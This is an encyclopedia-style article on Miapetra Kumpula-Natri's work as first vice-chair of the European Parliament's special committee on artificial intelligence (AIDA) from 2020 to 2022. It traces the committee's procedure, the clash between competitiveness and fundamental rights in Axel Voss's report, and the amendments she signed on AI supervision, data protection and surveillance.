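# Miapetra Kumpula-Natri and the European Parliament's special committee on artificial intelligence, 2020–2022

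## The committee and Kumpula-Natri's role in it

Miapetra Kumpula-Natri (born 1972) is a Finnish Social Democrat who was a member of the European Parliament from July 2014 to July 2024. She sat with the Progressive Alliance of Socialists and Democrats (S&D), the Parliament's main centre-left political group. She belonged to the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy and specialised in digital law. She was an IT engineer by background, according to Digital Watch, a website on internet governance. She was Parliament's rapporteur, the member who drafts a report and leads the negotiations on it, for rules on mobile roaming and later for the European strategy for data. According to her MyData speaker biography, *Miapetra Kumpula-Natri*, she also represented her group on the Data Governance Act and the AI Act, and then on the Data Act.

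Kumpula-Natri was first vice-chair of the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA) from September 2020 to March 2022. The committee wrote a non-binding report with a roadmap for AI in the EU up to 2030, and its political groups disagreed over how to weigh Europe's competitiveness against the protection of rights. She neither drafted the report nor negotiated it for her group. Her part is therefore harder to trace than the rapporteur's, and the evidence is mostly in minutes, lists of amendments and roll-call votes (votes recorded by member's name).

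### Why Parliament set up the committee

Parliament does most of its work in standing committees, each with its own field, such as industry or civil liberties. A special committee is temporary and covers a subject that spans those fields. *MEPs are struggling to agree on creation of special committees*, from the Brussels news agency Agence Europe, traced the plan for a set of them to Klaus Welle, Parliament's Secretary-General, and Antonio Tajani, its former President, who had earlier proposed a working group on digital issues. Manfred Weber, chair of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), took up the suggestion and pressed for a committee on cancer as well. The leaders of the three largest groups, the EPP, the S&D and the liberal Renew Europe, then reached a deal.

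Before the leaders of the European Parliament's political groups met in March 2020, Petitjean and Fontana reported in *Artificial intelligence paralyses discussions on European Parliament special committees* that the talks had stalled over the AI committee's title. The S&D wanted it to deal with artificial intelligence alone, while Renew wanted a wider digital mandate. Several groups were already working on own-initiative reports on digital policy, especially on the future Digital Services Act, and a committee with a wide remit would presumably have overlapped with them. The groups had already settled the chairs: cancer for the EPP, disinformation and a tax subcommittee for the S&D, and artificial intelligence for Renew. So half a year before AIDA first met, the S&D had given up any claim to lead it, and a vice-chair was the highest office one of its members could expect there.

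Parliament set up the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA) on 18 June 2020 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2022). The vote was 574 to 41, with 72 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Decision on setting up a special committee on artificial intelligence*. AIDA had 33 members and a term of 12 months. Its first task was to analyse the future impact of AI on the EU economy, in fields including employment, health, education, defence, farming and e-government. It was also to investigate the challenges of deploying AI and its contribution to business value and growth, and to study the strategies of countries outside the EU. At the end of its term, it was to give Parliament's standing committees an evaluation with common EU objectives for the medium and long term, and a roadmap for reaching them.

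The committee's mandate is largely economic. The official summary of its tasks does not list fundamental rights as a separate item, although the Commission papers that Parliament gave the committee as a starting point included the White Paper on "excellence and trust" and a report on safety and liability. Members could cite those papers to argue that the final text should say more about rights, or cite the mandate itself to argue that it should be about growth.

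The committee held its first meeting on 23 September 2020 and elected its officers by acclamation, without a contest. According to the minutes, the European Parliament's *Procès verbal Réunion du 23 septembre 2020* (2020), the members chose Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian from Renew, as chair and Kumpula-Natri as first vice-chair. Geoffroy Didier of France and Edina Tóth of Hungary, both from the EPP, became second and third vice-chairs, and Birgit Sippel, a German Social Democrat, became fourth. Kumpula-Natri and Sippel gave the S&D two of the five places on the committee's bureau. In his first statement as chair, published in the European Parliament's press release *New committee on Artificial Intelligence begins its work*, Tudorache said he wanted AI that respected people's rights and excluded discrimination, and that he also wanted industry to thrive.

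In March 2021 Parliament extended AIDA's twelve-month mandate by six months, as Agence Europe's *Extension of special committees* (2021) reported. The mandate ended on 23 March 2022, the day after the committee's last vote.

### How an own-initiative report comes about

To produce an own-initiative report, a committee takes up a subject and writes down what it thinks the EU should do. It then asks the whole Parliament to adopt the text as a resolution. Most of Parliament's legislative work begins when the European Commission proposes a law, but an own-initiative report starts without such a proposal.

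AIDA began with hearings, where outside experts spoke and then took questions from members. It often held these jointly with the standing committee responsible for the field. The hearings covered AI and the European Green Deal in January 2021, foreign policy and defence in March, and agriculture in June. The committee turned some of this material into working papers. The European Parliament's *AIDA Working Paper on ‘AI, Agriculture and Food Security’* summarises the two expert panels, then sets out contributions from the political groups.

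Rapporteur Axel Voss, a German member of the EPP, then presented his draft to the committee on 9 November 2021, according to the news site IEU Monitoring (2022). Members had until noon on 16 December to table amendments, and they debated them on 13 January 2022.

When several groups propose amendments to the same passages, a committee rarely votes on them one by one. Each of the other groups appoints a negotiator, or shadow rapporteur, who tries to agree with the rapporteur on a single text, called a compromise amendment. In AIDA this went slowly. When members debated the report on 10 February, the negotiators had finished only the first chapter and parts of the second, such as the passages on medicine, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, last sticking points of Axel Voss’ report debated*. AI in the Green Deal, job security and parts of the text on the future of democracy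 were still open, with less than six weeks to go.

The committee voted on 22 March 2022, in two steps. The European Parliament's *Procès-verbal de la réunion du mardi 22 mars 2022* (2022) records that in the morning the committee adopted every compromise amendment, and all the individual amendments that these covered lapsed. In the afternoon the members adopted the whole text in a roll-call vote. A lapsed amendment was not voted down. Its substance may have gone into the compromise, in full or in part, or the negotiators may have dropped it, and anyone following a single member's amendments has to compare the texts to find out which.

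The committee's report included a motion for a resolution, as Pingen (2022) explained in *AIDA Adopts Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*. The motion went last to the plenary, the sitting of the whole Parliament, which adopted it in Strasbourg on 3 May 2022, according to IEU Monitoring (2022).

### What the report could and could not do

The resolution states a political position. It gives citizens no rights they can enforce in court and imposes no duties on companies or governments, and the Commission is free to ignore its recommendations. This was by design, as the committee's powers were already limited to non-legislative own-initiative reports in the talks of early 2020, as Petitjean and Fontana noted.

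The AI Act, by contrast, is a law that binds those who develop and use AI systems in the EU. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, when AIDA was about seven months old, and it became law in 2024, after Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) had agreed on its wording. AIDA had no formal say over it. Seven other committees were responsible for the work, according to Table.Media's *AI regulation Parliament wants to process dossier in a rush* (2022). The internal market and civil liberties committees led, the legal affairs committee had sole charge of some parts, such as transparency requirements, and four more, including Kumpula-Natri's industry committee, gave opinions. Table.Media added that AIDA's findings would also be used in the work.

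AIDA's work overlapped with Parliament's work on the AI Act for almost a year, on the same subject and with some of the same people. A member who lost an argument in AIDA could raise it again on the AI Act, whose wording would be legally binding. Kumpula-Natri's work on the AI Act, which appears in her MyData biography, was separate and is not evidence of what she did in AIDA.

### Who did what for the Socialists and Democrats

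The S&D divided its work on the AIDA report among several people. The S&D Group's *Artificial intelligence is worth nothing if it does not serve human beings*, a statement published the day after the committee vote, lists Brando Benifei, an Italian member, as the group's negotiator on the report and Ibán García del Blanco, a Spaniard, as its spokesperson in the committee. Benifei therefore negotiated the compromises with Voss. García del Blanco spoke for the group in the committee's debates. At the Green Deal hearing, for example, he was the first S&D member to take the floor, according to the minutes.

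Kumpula-Natri and Sippel held committee offices, to which all the committee's members had elected them, whereas Benifei and García del Blanco held tasks assigned by their group. The S&D's statement quoted the two men but not her. The group wrote that it had "made sure" the text included provisions for human-centric AI. It was claiming that result for the S&D as a whole, and the sentence on its own is not grounds for crediting any part of the result to her. Like any member, she could still sign amendments, and she did so with colleagues from her group.

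### What a first vice-chair does

A vice-chair's main duty is to preside when the chair is away or hands over. Whoever presides opens the meeting, takes the members through the agenda and introduces the guests. The office gave Kumpula-Natri no control over Voss's draft and did not entitle her to a seat in the talks on the compromises. In the final vote she had one of the 33 votes.

The vice-chairs evidently shared the work of standing in for the chair, and Kumpula-Natri did not always do it even though she was first vice-chair. On 14 January 2021, Tudorache opened a meeting with academic experts on AI and law and then handed it to Tóth, the third vice-chair, although the European Parliament's *Procès verbal Réunion du 14 janvier 2021* (2021) lists Kumpula-Natri as present.

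She chaired at least two meetings, both in the autumn of 2021, when Tudorache was not on the attendance list. The first, on 30 September, was close to her own field. It began with an exchange with Kilian Gross, the Commission official whose unit developed and coordinated AI policy, followed by a public hearing on AI and the data strategy. According to the European Parliament's *Procès-verbal Réunion du 30 septembre 2021* (2021), Kumpula-Natri gave the opening remarks at the hearing. The speakers on the first panel were Jeremy Rollison of Microsoft, Gemma Galdón of the consultancy Eticas, Stefaan Verhulst of New York University's GovLab and Walter Palmetshofer of the Open Knowledge Foundation. In the discussion that followed, she also spoke as an S&D member, although she was chairing the meeting. Radosław Sikorski, a Polish member of the EPP, introduced the second panel and closed the hearing.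 Kumpula-Natri appears as *présidente* in the opening line of the minutes only because she was in the chair that morning, and is listed as vice-chair further down.

On 11 October she opened a joint hearing with the transport committee and chaired its first panel, on how AI would affect transport and mobility by 2030. The experts included a researcher from the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, and the founder of Einride, a maker of electric and driverless lorries. Karima Delli, who chaired the transport committee, also gave opening remarks, then chaired the second panel and closed the meeting. The attendance list in the European Parliament's *Procès-verbal Réunion du 11 octobre 2021* (2021) marks Delli, but not Kumpula-Natri, as present in the room, so Kumpula-Natri probably presided by video link, as was common during the pandemic.

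At other meetings she took part as one member among others. The European Parliament's *Procès-verbal Réunion du 26 octobre 2020* (2020) lists her as one of 18 members who spoke in an exchange on 26 October 2020 with Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, about the coming proposals for AI and data. At the Green Deal hearing of 27 January 2021 she spoke for the S&D near the end of the first panel, according to the European Parliament's *Procès-verbal Réunion du 27 janvier 2021* (2021). These minutes give names and topics but seldom members' arguments, so they are better evidence of her attendance than of her influence.

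Tudorache was the committee's public face. He led a mission to Washington in November 2021, according to IEU Monitoring. Agence Europe's *Delegation of MEPs to Washington reiterate need for human-centric regulation* reported that six AIDA members met American counterparts on the trip. Whether Kumpula-Natri was one of the six is uncertain. Tudorache also spoke for AIDA when it met members of national parliaments that month (IEU Monitoring, 2021). The working papers give little help in tracing her part, since the political contributions in the one on farming came from the political groups and not from individual members.

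## Competitiveness and rights: the case for each, and what she said

Voss and the S&D both wanted a strong European AI industry, and both said it should serve people. They disagreed about what the EU should do when a rule that protects people also slows companies down.

### Voss's case for catching up

Voss made the economic case in the European Parliament's *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2 November 2021). He described digital markets as a "winner-takes-most" economy, in which companies that disrupt a market early gain a disproportionate share of it and then use the data they collect to stay ahead. He expected AI to repeat this pattern more strongly. European companies had done badly in earlier digital markets, and only eight of the top 200 digital companies were based in the EU.

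He then compared the EU with the United States and China on a series of measures.

| Measure | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies among the 100 leading in AI | 4 | the vast majority | 3 |
| Share of AI start-ups | 22% | 40% | 11% |
| Acquisitions of AI companies, 2020 | 30 | 130 | 3 |
| Private investment in AI, 2018 | €3.4 billion | €31 billion | €21 billion |
| Venture capital and private equity | €1.2 billion | €12.3 billion | €4.8 billion |
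| Public investment in AI per year | €1 billion | €5.1 billion | up to €6.8 billion |
| Research spending by software and computer services firms, 2019 | €12.5 billion | €100 billion | €20 billion |

He added that only 7% of EU companies were using AI and 30% planned to. A quarter of people in the EU could connect to a 5G network, compared with 76% in the United States, and 42% of the EU's population lacked basic digital skills. He concluded that the EU was "on the losing side" and had little time left to act.

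The figures vary in quality. The figure on companies' use of AI came from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. The investment totals were three years old and came from Deutsche Bank's research arm, and the ranking of the top 100 companies came from a technology website. Voss also wrote that AI would add more than "EUR 11 billion" to the world economy by 2030. He must have meant trillion, because he said the amount almost matched China's GDP. More seriously, he claimed that the EU was behind both rivals "in virtually every category", although by his own numbers it was ahead of China on leading companies, start-ups and acquisitions. He was right about funding, where his numbers put the EU last on every measure.

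Up to this point Voss had made an ordinary plea for investment. He then brought in values by discussing technical standards, the agreed specifications that let products work together and sell across borders. Chinese nationals, he wrote, had taken leading positions in the world's three largest standard-setting organisations, and the Chinese government had signed standards and cooperation agreements with 52 countries through the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of investment abroad. He argued that several of the standards it promoted, especially on state surveillance and individual liberties, conflicted with EU values, and that the spread of Chinese technology would also spread the political assumptions built into it.

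Voss also argued that Europe's high wages and generous welfare systems depend financially on its ability to compete, a link between growth and values that should have appealed to the centre-left. When he presented the draft to the committee, he voiced fears that "EU values will be marginalised, that our companies will be sidelined", as quoted in Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence development, draft ‘Voss’ report presented to European Parliament*.

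Voss therefore thought the EU should regulate sparingly. He believed the vast majority of AI systems carried little or no risk, and he wanted legal safeguards only for dangerous uses, with companies regulating the rest themselves. He favoured an exemption for dealings between businesses, which can settle liability by contract. He also thought strict data protection handicapped European developers by leaving them with less data than their American and Chinese competitors.

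The weakest step in this argument is the claim that falling behind commercially means losing influence over rules. Voss himself said that China had pursued its place in the standards bodies as state policy. The EU could presumably respond with a policy of its own, whether or not it had an AI giant. Voss also conceded that the EU was ahead on regulation, and he saw a chance to repeat the "Brussels effect", in which companies elsewhere adopt EU rules in order to sell there. That influence depends more on Europe's customers than on its AI companies, though he could fairly reply that it will shrink if the EU's economy does.

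### The limits the S&D wanted

The S&D accepted much of the economic argument. In the group's statement of 23 March 2022, its negotiator, Benifei, said he had "no doubt" that the EU's competitiveness depended on AI. But he said that AI must not undo the protection of personal data, and that no business benefit could justify the submission of workers to AI. He also said it would be unacceptable if digital surveillance and "management by algorithm", where software directs or assesses staff, made working conditions worse.

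On 3 May, the day of the plenary vote, the S&D Group went further in *Artificial intelligence must benefit humans, not just be a tool*. Benifei now said that Europe should allow neither the surveillance of workers nor biometric recognition in public spaces, which identifies people by their faces or other bodily features. García del Blanco said that AI surveillance at work severely compromised fundamental rights and mental health.

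Benifei's position was stronger than the "balance" he described as the group's aim in March, because if no benefit can justify a practice, its benefits shouldn't be weighed at all. The best argument for such a limit starts from Voss's own premise that Europe should compete so that it can keep its liberties and its social model. If Europe caught up by watching its workers and scanning its streets, it would give up part of what it was competing to keep. Benifei came close to saying this when he called Europe a "world champion" in privacy, data protection and workers' rights and refused to see those achievements undermined. But neither he nor García del Blanco estimated what the limits would cost European companies, which would matter to anyone persuaded by Voss's figures.

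Despite their different slogans, the two sides agreed on several points. Voss, too, called for a "human-centred" approach and was concerned about AI surveillance at work and in schools. He condemned the large-scale scoring of citizens by public authorities. Both sides wanted better digital skills, more help for small companies and a leading role for Europe in setting global standards.

They disagreed over outright bans. In the European Parliament draft, Voss complained that many policymakers argued for categorical bans without first checking whether they were necessary and proportionate. He thought such bans could hold back companies and might even harm security and fundamental rights. He considered biometric technology "highly appropriate and beneficial" in some uses, with examples ranging from identifying victims of human trafficking to penalising illegal parking. A supporter of the S&D's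 position could accept the first use and still question the need for facial recognition in the second.

### The "digital colony"

The draft's introduction was much more dramatic than its policy proposals. Voss called the technology race a "fight for survival" and warned that, unless it acted quickly and boldly, the EU would end up as a "digital colony" of other powers, among them China and the United States. He thought this could cost Europeans their personal freedoms and social security, and make the EU politically unstable.

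The wording mattered because readers who believed the EU was fighting for survival would find it hard to defend any safeguard that slowed it down. The phrase also presented the United States, like China, as a would-be colonial power, which fitted poorly with a later passage in which Voss hoped that democratic nations would work together on minimum standards for AI.

The official summary of the adopted resolution, the European Parliament's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (2022), describes the same danger in drier terms. According to the summary, the EU has lagged behind, especially compared with China and the United States, so others may develop future standards without enough European input. It describes these others as "often" undemocratic, a label that does not fit the United States. Voss's argument about standards evidently survived the negotiations. Neither of the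 S&D's two statements mentions the "digital colony", and it is uncertain whether the group pressed for the calmer language.

Voss sounded more optimistic by the end. On 22 March 2022, hours before the committee voted, he said that the EU "will be able to take the lead in AI" (EPP Group, *Artificial intelligence can increase European productivity by 11 to 37% by 2035*, 2022). Less than five months earlier, he had put the EU on the losing side. Europe's position had hardly changed since then, but he now had a finished report to recommend.

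### What Kumpula-Natri wrote and said

Kumpula-Natri had addressed the same questions before Voss wrote his draft. Her fullest statement is an article for Social Europe, an online magazine. It almost certainly dates from 2020, since she refers to a Commission paper on data "in February" and to data laws that the Commission had not yet proposed. She wrote it as rapporteur on the European data strategy and did not mention AIDA, so it is evidence of the views she brought to the committee, not of her work there.

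Parts of her argument could have come from Voss. She argued that AI needs data, and that Europe "cannot be number one in the world" in reaping the benefits unless data flow between companies, public bodies and countries. She also said that lawmakers must not stifle innovation, and that Europeans must define the rules and values of the digital market themselves and not settle for "what others dictate". Here she voiced the fear behind the phrase "digital colony" without using the phrase.

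Voss worried mainly about Europe's position against other powers, while Kumpula-Natri first asked who would benefit from the data, and whether it would end up "in the hands of a few global actors" and enrich only people who were already wealthy. She wanted competition policy to prevent this and citizens to have more control over their data. She wrote that the digital revolution must not lead to a "race to the bottom" on labour and social standards.

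She linked competitiveness and rights through trust and skills. People tend to avoid or resist technology they do not understand, she argued, so a country that wants its citizens and companies to use AI has to teach them about it. Her example was *Elements of AI*, a free online course that the University of Helsinki and a partner company offered with the aim of teaching the basics to 1% of Finns. They soon reached that goal, and Finland extended it to 1% of Europeans during its 2019 presidency of the Council. By the time she wrote, more than 430,000 people from over 160 countries had taken the course.

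She made a similar case for bringing more women into technology. AI systems can pick up biases from the real-life data they learn from, so the people who build and use these systems need to be diverse. Women made up most of the course's participants in the Nordic countries and more than 40% elsewhere. After the course had run for a while, the number of women applying to study computer science at Helsinki rose by 80%. She did not show that the course caused the rise, and other things may have contributed.

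Her next contribution came in May 2021, when she spoke in Parliament's debate on a report on AI and the digital single market. The European Parliament's *Digital future of Europe* (2021) dates the debate to 19 May and the vote to the next day. Her position is easier to see in the amendments she had already submitted to two committees than in her speech. Parltrack's *Activities of Miapetra KUMPULA-NATRI related to 2020/2216(INI)*, a page from an independent database of Parliament's records, lists 37 amendments in her name. She submitted 29 to the industry committee and eight to the trade committee, where she also followed the file for her group. Members often sign amendments together, so the wording may not be hers alone.

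One of the new paragraphs joins the two cases. It recognises that the EU is lagging behind in the global competition over AI and proposes that it lead in one part of the market, services for citizens and businesses, by making fundamental rights, ethics and legal safeguards a selling point. Another paragraph treats access to data as a "transparent trade-off" in which citizens allow the use of their data and receive better public services and more competitive offers in return. Voss would later count strict data protection as a burden on developers, but this paragraph treats openness about data as one of the conditions for developers to get it.

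She called for retraining for people whose jobs AI might displace, and for employees' right to know where and how their data are collected. In the same paragraph, she asked employers and unions to explore how AI could raise productivity. Another amendment would have let people dealing with an automated system have a human check and correct its decisions. In the trade committee, she asked for better financing and export credits for European technology companies, an industrial policy that Voss could have supported. She also cited the statistic that 42% of EU citizens lack basic digital skills, which Voss used six months later.

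In these texts, Kumpula-Natri favoured neither competitiveness nor rights. She had a reason to think that the two aims support each other, because people who trust a technology will use it, and companies need users. But the aims can also conflict. An employer may well find that close monitoring raises output, and a right to know about the monitoring does not stop it. In 2022 the S&D argued that such surveillance should not happen at all. Kumpula-Natri's article and her amendments of 2021 contain no comparable limit, though they were about other files and came before the final stage of the argument in AIDA.

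She also spoke in the plenary debate on the AIDA report on 3 May 2022. The minutes, the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in a digital age (debate)* (2022), show that Voss introduced the report, Benifei spoke for the S&D, and Kumpula-Natri spoke later as an individual member. They record only the order of speakers. AI was a small part of her work in the chamber. Parltrack's *64 Plenary speeches of Miapetra KUMPULA-NATRI* lists three debates with AI in the title, the third on the AI Act, among many more on energy, trade and data.

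### Her views since leaving the European Parliament

Kumpula-Natri returned to the Finnish parliament in 2024, and on 17 September she joined a debate there on AI. Sinuhe Wallinheimo of the conservative National Coalition Party had just said that the EU was probably regulating AI too much and that its competitiveness would suffer. In her reply, recorded in the parliament's *Punkt i protokollet PR 86/2024 rd* (2024), she recalled that when she was an engineering student in the early 1990s, companies were wondering whether they needed a website. She said that hesitating over AI now made as little sense. She added that AI could do harm, but that its possibilities lay above all in good uses, and that the EU now had a framework to build on.

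She then answered the complaint about regulation by criticising the Finnish government. She suggested that it had yet to tell companies which authority would handle the "sandboxes", schemes in which businesses try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision, and that companies could start experimenting once they knew. She was defending the EU's rules as helpful to companies, much as she had in 2021, but now the rules existed and she could complain that they were being applied late.

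She gave a fuller defence on 12 May 2025, while moderating a session at EuroDIG, a European forum on internet governance. She was there as a vice-president of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The transcript in EuroDIG's *Working Together for a Human-Centred Digital Future* (2025) is machine-generated, so some of her exact words are uncertain, but her argument is clear enough. A data protection consultant in the audience doubted that lawmakers could regulate a technology before they knew what it would do. She answered that the AI Act regulates uses of the technology rather than the technology itself. Voss had called for this approach in 2021.

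She drew a comparison with medicines, saying that nobody would want to call the pharmacy and consent to a drug of unknown safety because the authorities wished to encourage innovation. She also asked lobbyists what they were trying to innovate if they could not respect democracy or protect human rights. These remarks are closer to the S&D's language of 2022 than anything in her 2020 article, since they treat some losses as unacceptable even for the sake of a new product.

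Even so, Kumpula-Natri did not see regulation and innovation as opposed. She said common international standards were good for the market because companies would not have to adapt to different rules in every country. She acknowledged that there was too much bureaucracy for small companies, but said lawmakers often go back and improve laws, and she thought it better to start early. She ended with a plan for the Finnish parliament to review the state of AI twice a year, including what had gone wrong and how many new AI companies the country had.

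## The amendments she signed on supervision, data and surveillance

Members tabled 1,384 amendments to Voss's draft, and Parliament published them in five documents on 21 December 2021. The amendments follow the order of the draft. Each one appears under the names of the members who signed it, usually without their reasons, and shows Voss's wording beside the proposed replacement.

Kumpula-Natri signed 42 of the 134 amendments in four ranges of these European Parliament lists: 1 to 42 in *Amendements 1* (2021), 556 to 568 in *Amendements 556* (2021), 826 to 886 in *Amendments 826* (2021) and 1109 to 1126 in *Ändringsförslag 1109* (2021). The ranges cover the draft's opening, surveillance, the supervision of AI, and research. Her share varies considerably between ranges, so her total across all five documents can't be reliably estimated from them.

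She signed all 42 amendments jointly with other members. Benifei's name comes first on 21, and most of the others begin with another S&D member, such as Eva Kaili of Greece, García del Blanco or Sven Mikser of Estonia. The order of names is the best clue in the lists to who wrote a text, though it isn't proof. Kumpula-Natri's name comes first on only five. Three of those concern children, one refers to UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, and one proposes a European research centre.

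She also signed mutually exclusive amendments to five paragraphs of the draft. For two of those paragraphs, she signed both a deletion and a rewrite. The S&D members presumably pooled their signatures so that Benifei could draw on every colleague's ideas in the negotiations. Members of other groups did the same.

### An agency or a board

Paragraph 104 of the draft was about who should make sure that all EU countries apply the coming AI laws in the same way. Voss wanted an "adequately resourced mechanism" for this and preferred a European AI Board to "a costly new EU Agency for AI". The board would include national supervisory authorities, the European Data Protection Board (where the EU's data protection authorities meet), the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity, a consumer group and the European standards organisations, among others.

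The European Parliament list has eleven amendments on the question, five of which she signed.

| Text | First signatory | Supervisory body | Signed by Kumpula-Natri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Voss (EPP) | A board, in preference to a "costly" agency | – |
| 826 | García del Blanco (S&D) | An agency in place of the board | Yes |
| 827 | Boeselager (Greens) | A "mechanism" of unspecified form | No |
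| 828 | Schaller-Baross (non-attached) | A board; no mention of an agency | No |
| 829 | Voss (EPP) | As in the draft, plus outside organisations without votes | No |
| 830 | Ansip (Renew) | "Strongly prefers" a board, with business representatives | No |
| 831 | Tudorache (Renew) | A board; no mention of an agency | No |
| 832 | Benifei (S&D) | A "body" of unspecified form | Yes |
| 833 | Kaili (S&D) | A board; no mention of an agency | Yes |
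| 834 | Barrena Arza (The Left) | As in the draft, minus the expert group on AI | No |
| 835 | Kaili (S&D) | New paragraph: consider a regulatory agency | Yes |
| 836 | García del Blanco (S&D) | New paragraph: an agency, to avoid fragmentation | Yes |

García del Blanco and Kaili wanted different agencies. His would mainly have coordinated and advised. It would have reviewed national authorities' incident reports every year, issued technical guidance, given tailored support to small companies and start-ups, and promoted AI literacy. In amendment 836 he added certificates of compliance and a centre of expertise for researchers and industry.

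Kaili and her co-signatories asked the Commission and the member states only to "consider" a regulator with powers of its own. It would have investigated suspected violations of rights, after complaints or on evidence from whistle-blowers, journalists and researchers. It would also have audited companies' assessments of their algorithms, and approved or rejected the algorithms' use in sensitive fields such as private healthcare. Companies could have submitted these assessments in confidence to protect trade secrets. The amendment refers to a process "we proposed for the public sector" but contains no such proposal, so someone probably copied the passage from a study.

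Kaili's two amendments are compatible, since the EU could set up a board first and a regulator later, and the same five members signed both. Benifei, who had to negotiate with Voss, deleted the preference for a board without asking for an agency. García del Blanco and Benifei did not sign each other's amendments to this paragraph, so the group's spokesperson and its negotiator had apparently not agreed on a position.

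Kumpula-Natri signed all five of these S&D amendments, as did Mikser and Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques of Portugal, so her signatures don't show whether she preferred an agency, a board or both. She was at least open to an agency, since an opponent would hardly have signed amendment 826, in which García del Blanco called an agency the "most suitable" and most cost-effective solution. None of the three texts she signed to replace paragraph 104 kept Voss's remark about the cost of an agency.

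The Left kept Voss's preference for a board, while Tudorache, from the liberal Renew group, dropped it, so the other groups did not divide clearly along left-right lines. Two of his Renew colleagues, Andrus Ansip and Stéphane Séjourné, signed both his amendment and amendment 830, in which a board was "strongly" preferred. Kumpula-Natri was therefore not unusual in signing alternative amendments.

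Voss called an agency costly and García del Blanco called it cost-effective, but neither the draft nor the amendments estimate its cost. The proposals differed more concretely on the role of business. In amendment 830, Ansip and his colleagues proposed giving representatives of private companies a place on the board. Voss and 16 EPP colleagues wanted to admit business, research and civil society organisations, but without votes. The texts that Kumpula-Natri signed gave companies no seat, though García del Blanco's agency would have held regular exchanges with them.

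### The GDPR and the use of personal data

In amendment 837, Voss and 14 EPP colleagues proposed a different approach to enforcement, with more use of sandboxes, public-private partnerships, technical standards and certification. They asked Parliament to learn from the "flaws" of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, one of which, they said, was its low rate of compliance. They argued that courts and regulators, which act after the event, would deal only superficially with the problems raised by new technology, and pointed to the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than the law. They proposed to insert this directly after paragraph 104, where Kaili and García del Blanco wanted their paragraphs on an agency.

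In Amendment 837, the EPP members did not ask for weaker privacy rights, and their point that enforcement after the event comes late has some merit. But they gave no figure for compliance, and low compliance could equally justify a stronger regulator. If many companies ignore a law, voluntary schemes will probably attract mainly those that already obey it. The two sides were closer on certification and disagreed mostly about who should run it. García del Blanco wanted his agency to issue certificates, while Voss and his colleagues proposed an open platform involving governments, civil society, businesses and accounting firms.

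Kumpula-Natri came to this dispute with more experience of data policy than most of the committee. She had drafted Parliament's report on the European data strategy, as MyData notes. Rapporteurs negotiate their reports, so her own opinions are clearer in the article she wrote while working on this one, which called for freer data flows and more control for citizens. In AIDA, she and eight colleagues asked for the resolution to cite the Data Governance Act, a proposed law on data sharing.

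The same nine members proposed adding Article 16 of the EU treaty, which gives everyone the right to the protection of their personal data, to the draft's legal basis. Voss had listed nine other articles, mostly about the internal market, industry, research and consumers. The Left also proposed adding Article 16.

Amendment 869, led by Kaili, went much further. It would have made AI developers guarantee that people could not be identified, except in exceptional circumstances and with their clear consent. Developers would also have had to obtain informed consent before "any man-machine interaction" and destroy data on request. This is stricter than the GDPR, which treats consent as only one of several lawful grounds for using personal data. It would also have been hard to apply, since a driver would presumably have had to consent before approaching a traffic light run by AI. The demand is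 hard to reconcile with Kumpula-Natri's wish for data to flow, and she also signed amendment 868, which would have deleted the whole paragraph that 869 sought to rewrite. Her signature on 869 is therefore weak evidence that she wanted a rule this strict.

Her position on children is clearer. Amendment 873, which begins with her name, required AI likely to affect children to meet "the highest available standards of safety, security and privacy", with these protections built in from the start and switched on by default. In two other amendments she led, she asked for references to the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child and the EU's strategy on children's rights. These proposals were narrower than Kaili's and would have been easier for companies to follow.

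### Risky systems and small companies

In paragraph 108, Voss argued for regulating risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and for leaving the rest to companies. Kumpula-Natri signed both Benifei's amendment to delete the paragraph and Kaili's amendment, which kept the principle but would have public authorities monitor companies' self-regulation and audit it if needed. Kaili also expected the number of high-risk uses to grow.

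Kumpula-Natri defended the same principle in 2025, so she probably did not sign the deletion to reject it. The deletion was more likely aimed at self-regulation, because it came with a new paragraph, amendment 863, in which she and her colleagues welcomed the Commission's division of AI systems into several levels of risk. They wrote that low-risk uses "are not 'risk-free'" and called for transparency towards users. They thought that high-risk systems could require a check by an outside body, and that public authorities should assess an AI system's impact before using it.

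The EPP did not always favour lighter rules. In amendment 870, Voss and his colleagues proposed classifying the development, testing and use of "general AI systems" as high-risk by default. Neither S&D amendment to the same paragraph contained such a rule.

The groups disagreed about how to help small companies. Voss defended his exemption for dealings between businesses partly by arguing that new legal obligations burden small firms and start-ups most. Kumpula-Natri signed the S&D's amendment to delete the exemption. Four Renew members kept it, but pointed out that small firms often have a weaker negotiating position than large ones. This undermines the case for the exemption, since a small company that cannot bargain on equal terms may need the law more than its larger partner does. The Greens likewise suggested that small businesses might need legal protection against dominant companies.

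The texts that Kumpula-Natri signed proposed helping small firms with the rules rather than freeing them from the rules. The agency García del Blanco proposed would have advised these firms. In another amendment, Benifei and his co-signatories asked for "a level playing field to foster AI uptake and innovation" and removed Voss's call for "flexibility" from the same sentence.

### Surveillance and the scoring of citizens

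In paragraph 63 of the draft, Voss complained that member states relied heavily on the police to collect data, and also on private firms that often worked without oversight and resold sensitive data. In paragraph 64, he condemned citizen scoring by public authorities.

Kumpula-Natri and nine S&D colleagues, including Sippel, rewrote both paragraphs in the European Parliament list. Amendment 565 condemned indiscriminate surveillance as well as scoring, and covered private organisations as well as public authorities. It added border controls to the areas of particular concern and discrimination to the dangers. The signatories warned that AI systems from outside the EU might put Europeans' personal data at risk because they could be easy to hack or trained on poor data. Their argument that building more AI in Europe would protect rights was close to Voss's reasoning about dependence on foreign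 technology.

The S&D members were less critical of the police than Voss had been in his draft. In amendment 561, they removed his remark about reliance on the police and wrote that governments generally left data collection to private firms, often without adequate supervision. They did add law enforcement and social security as areas where serious wrongdoing had occurred. Voss and his EPP colleagues also removed the reference to the police, and wrote instead that data protection authorities independently reviewed what governments collected. The two groups appear to have had different reasons for removing it.

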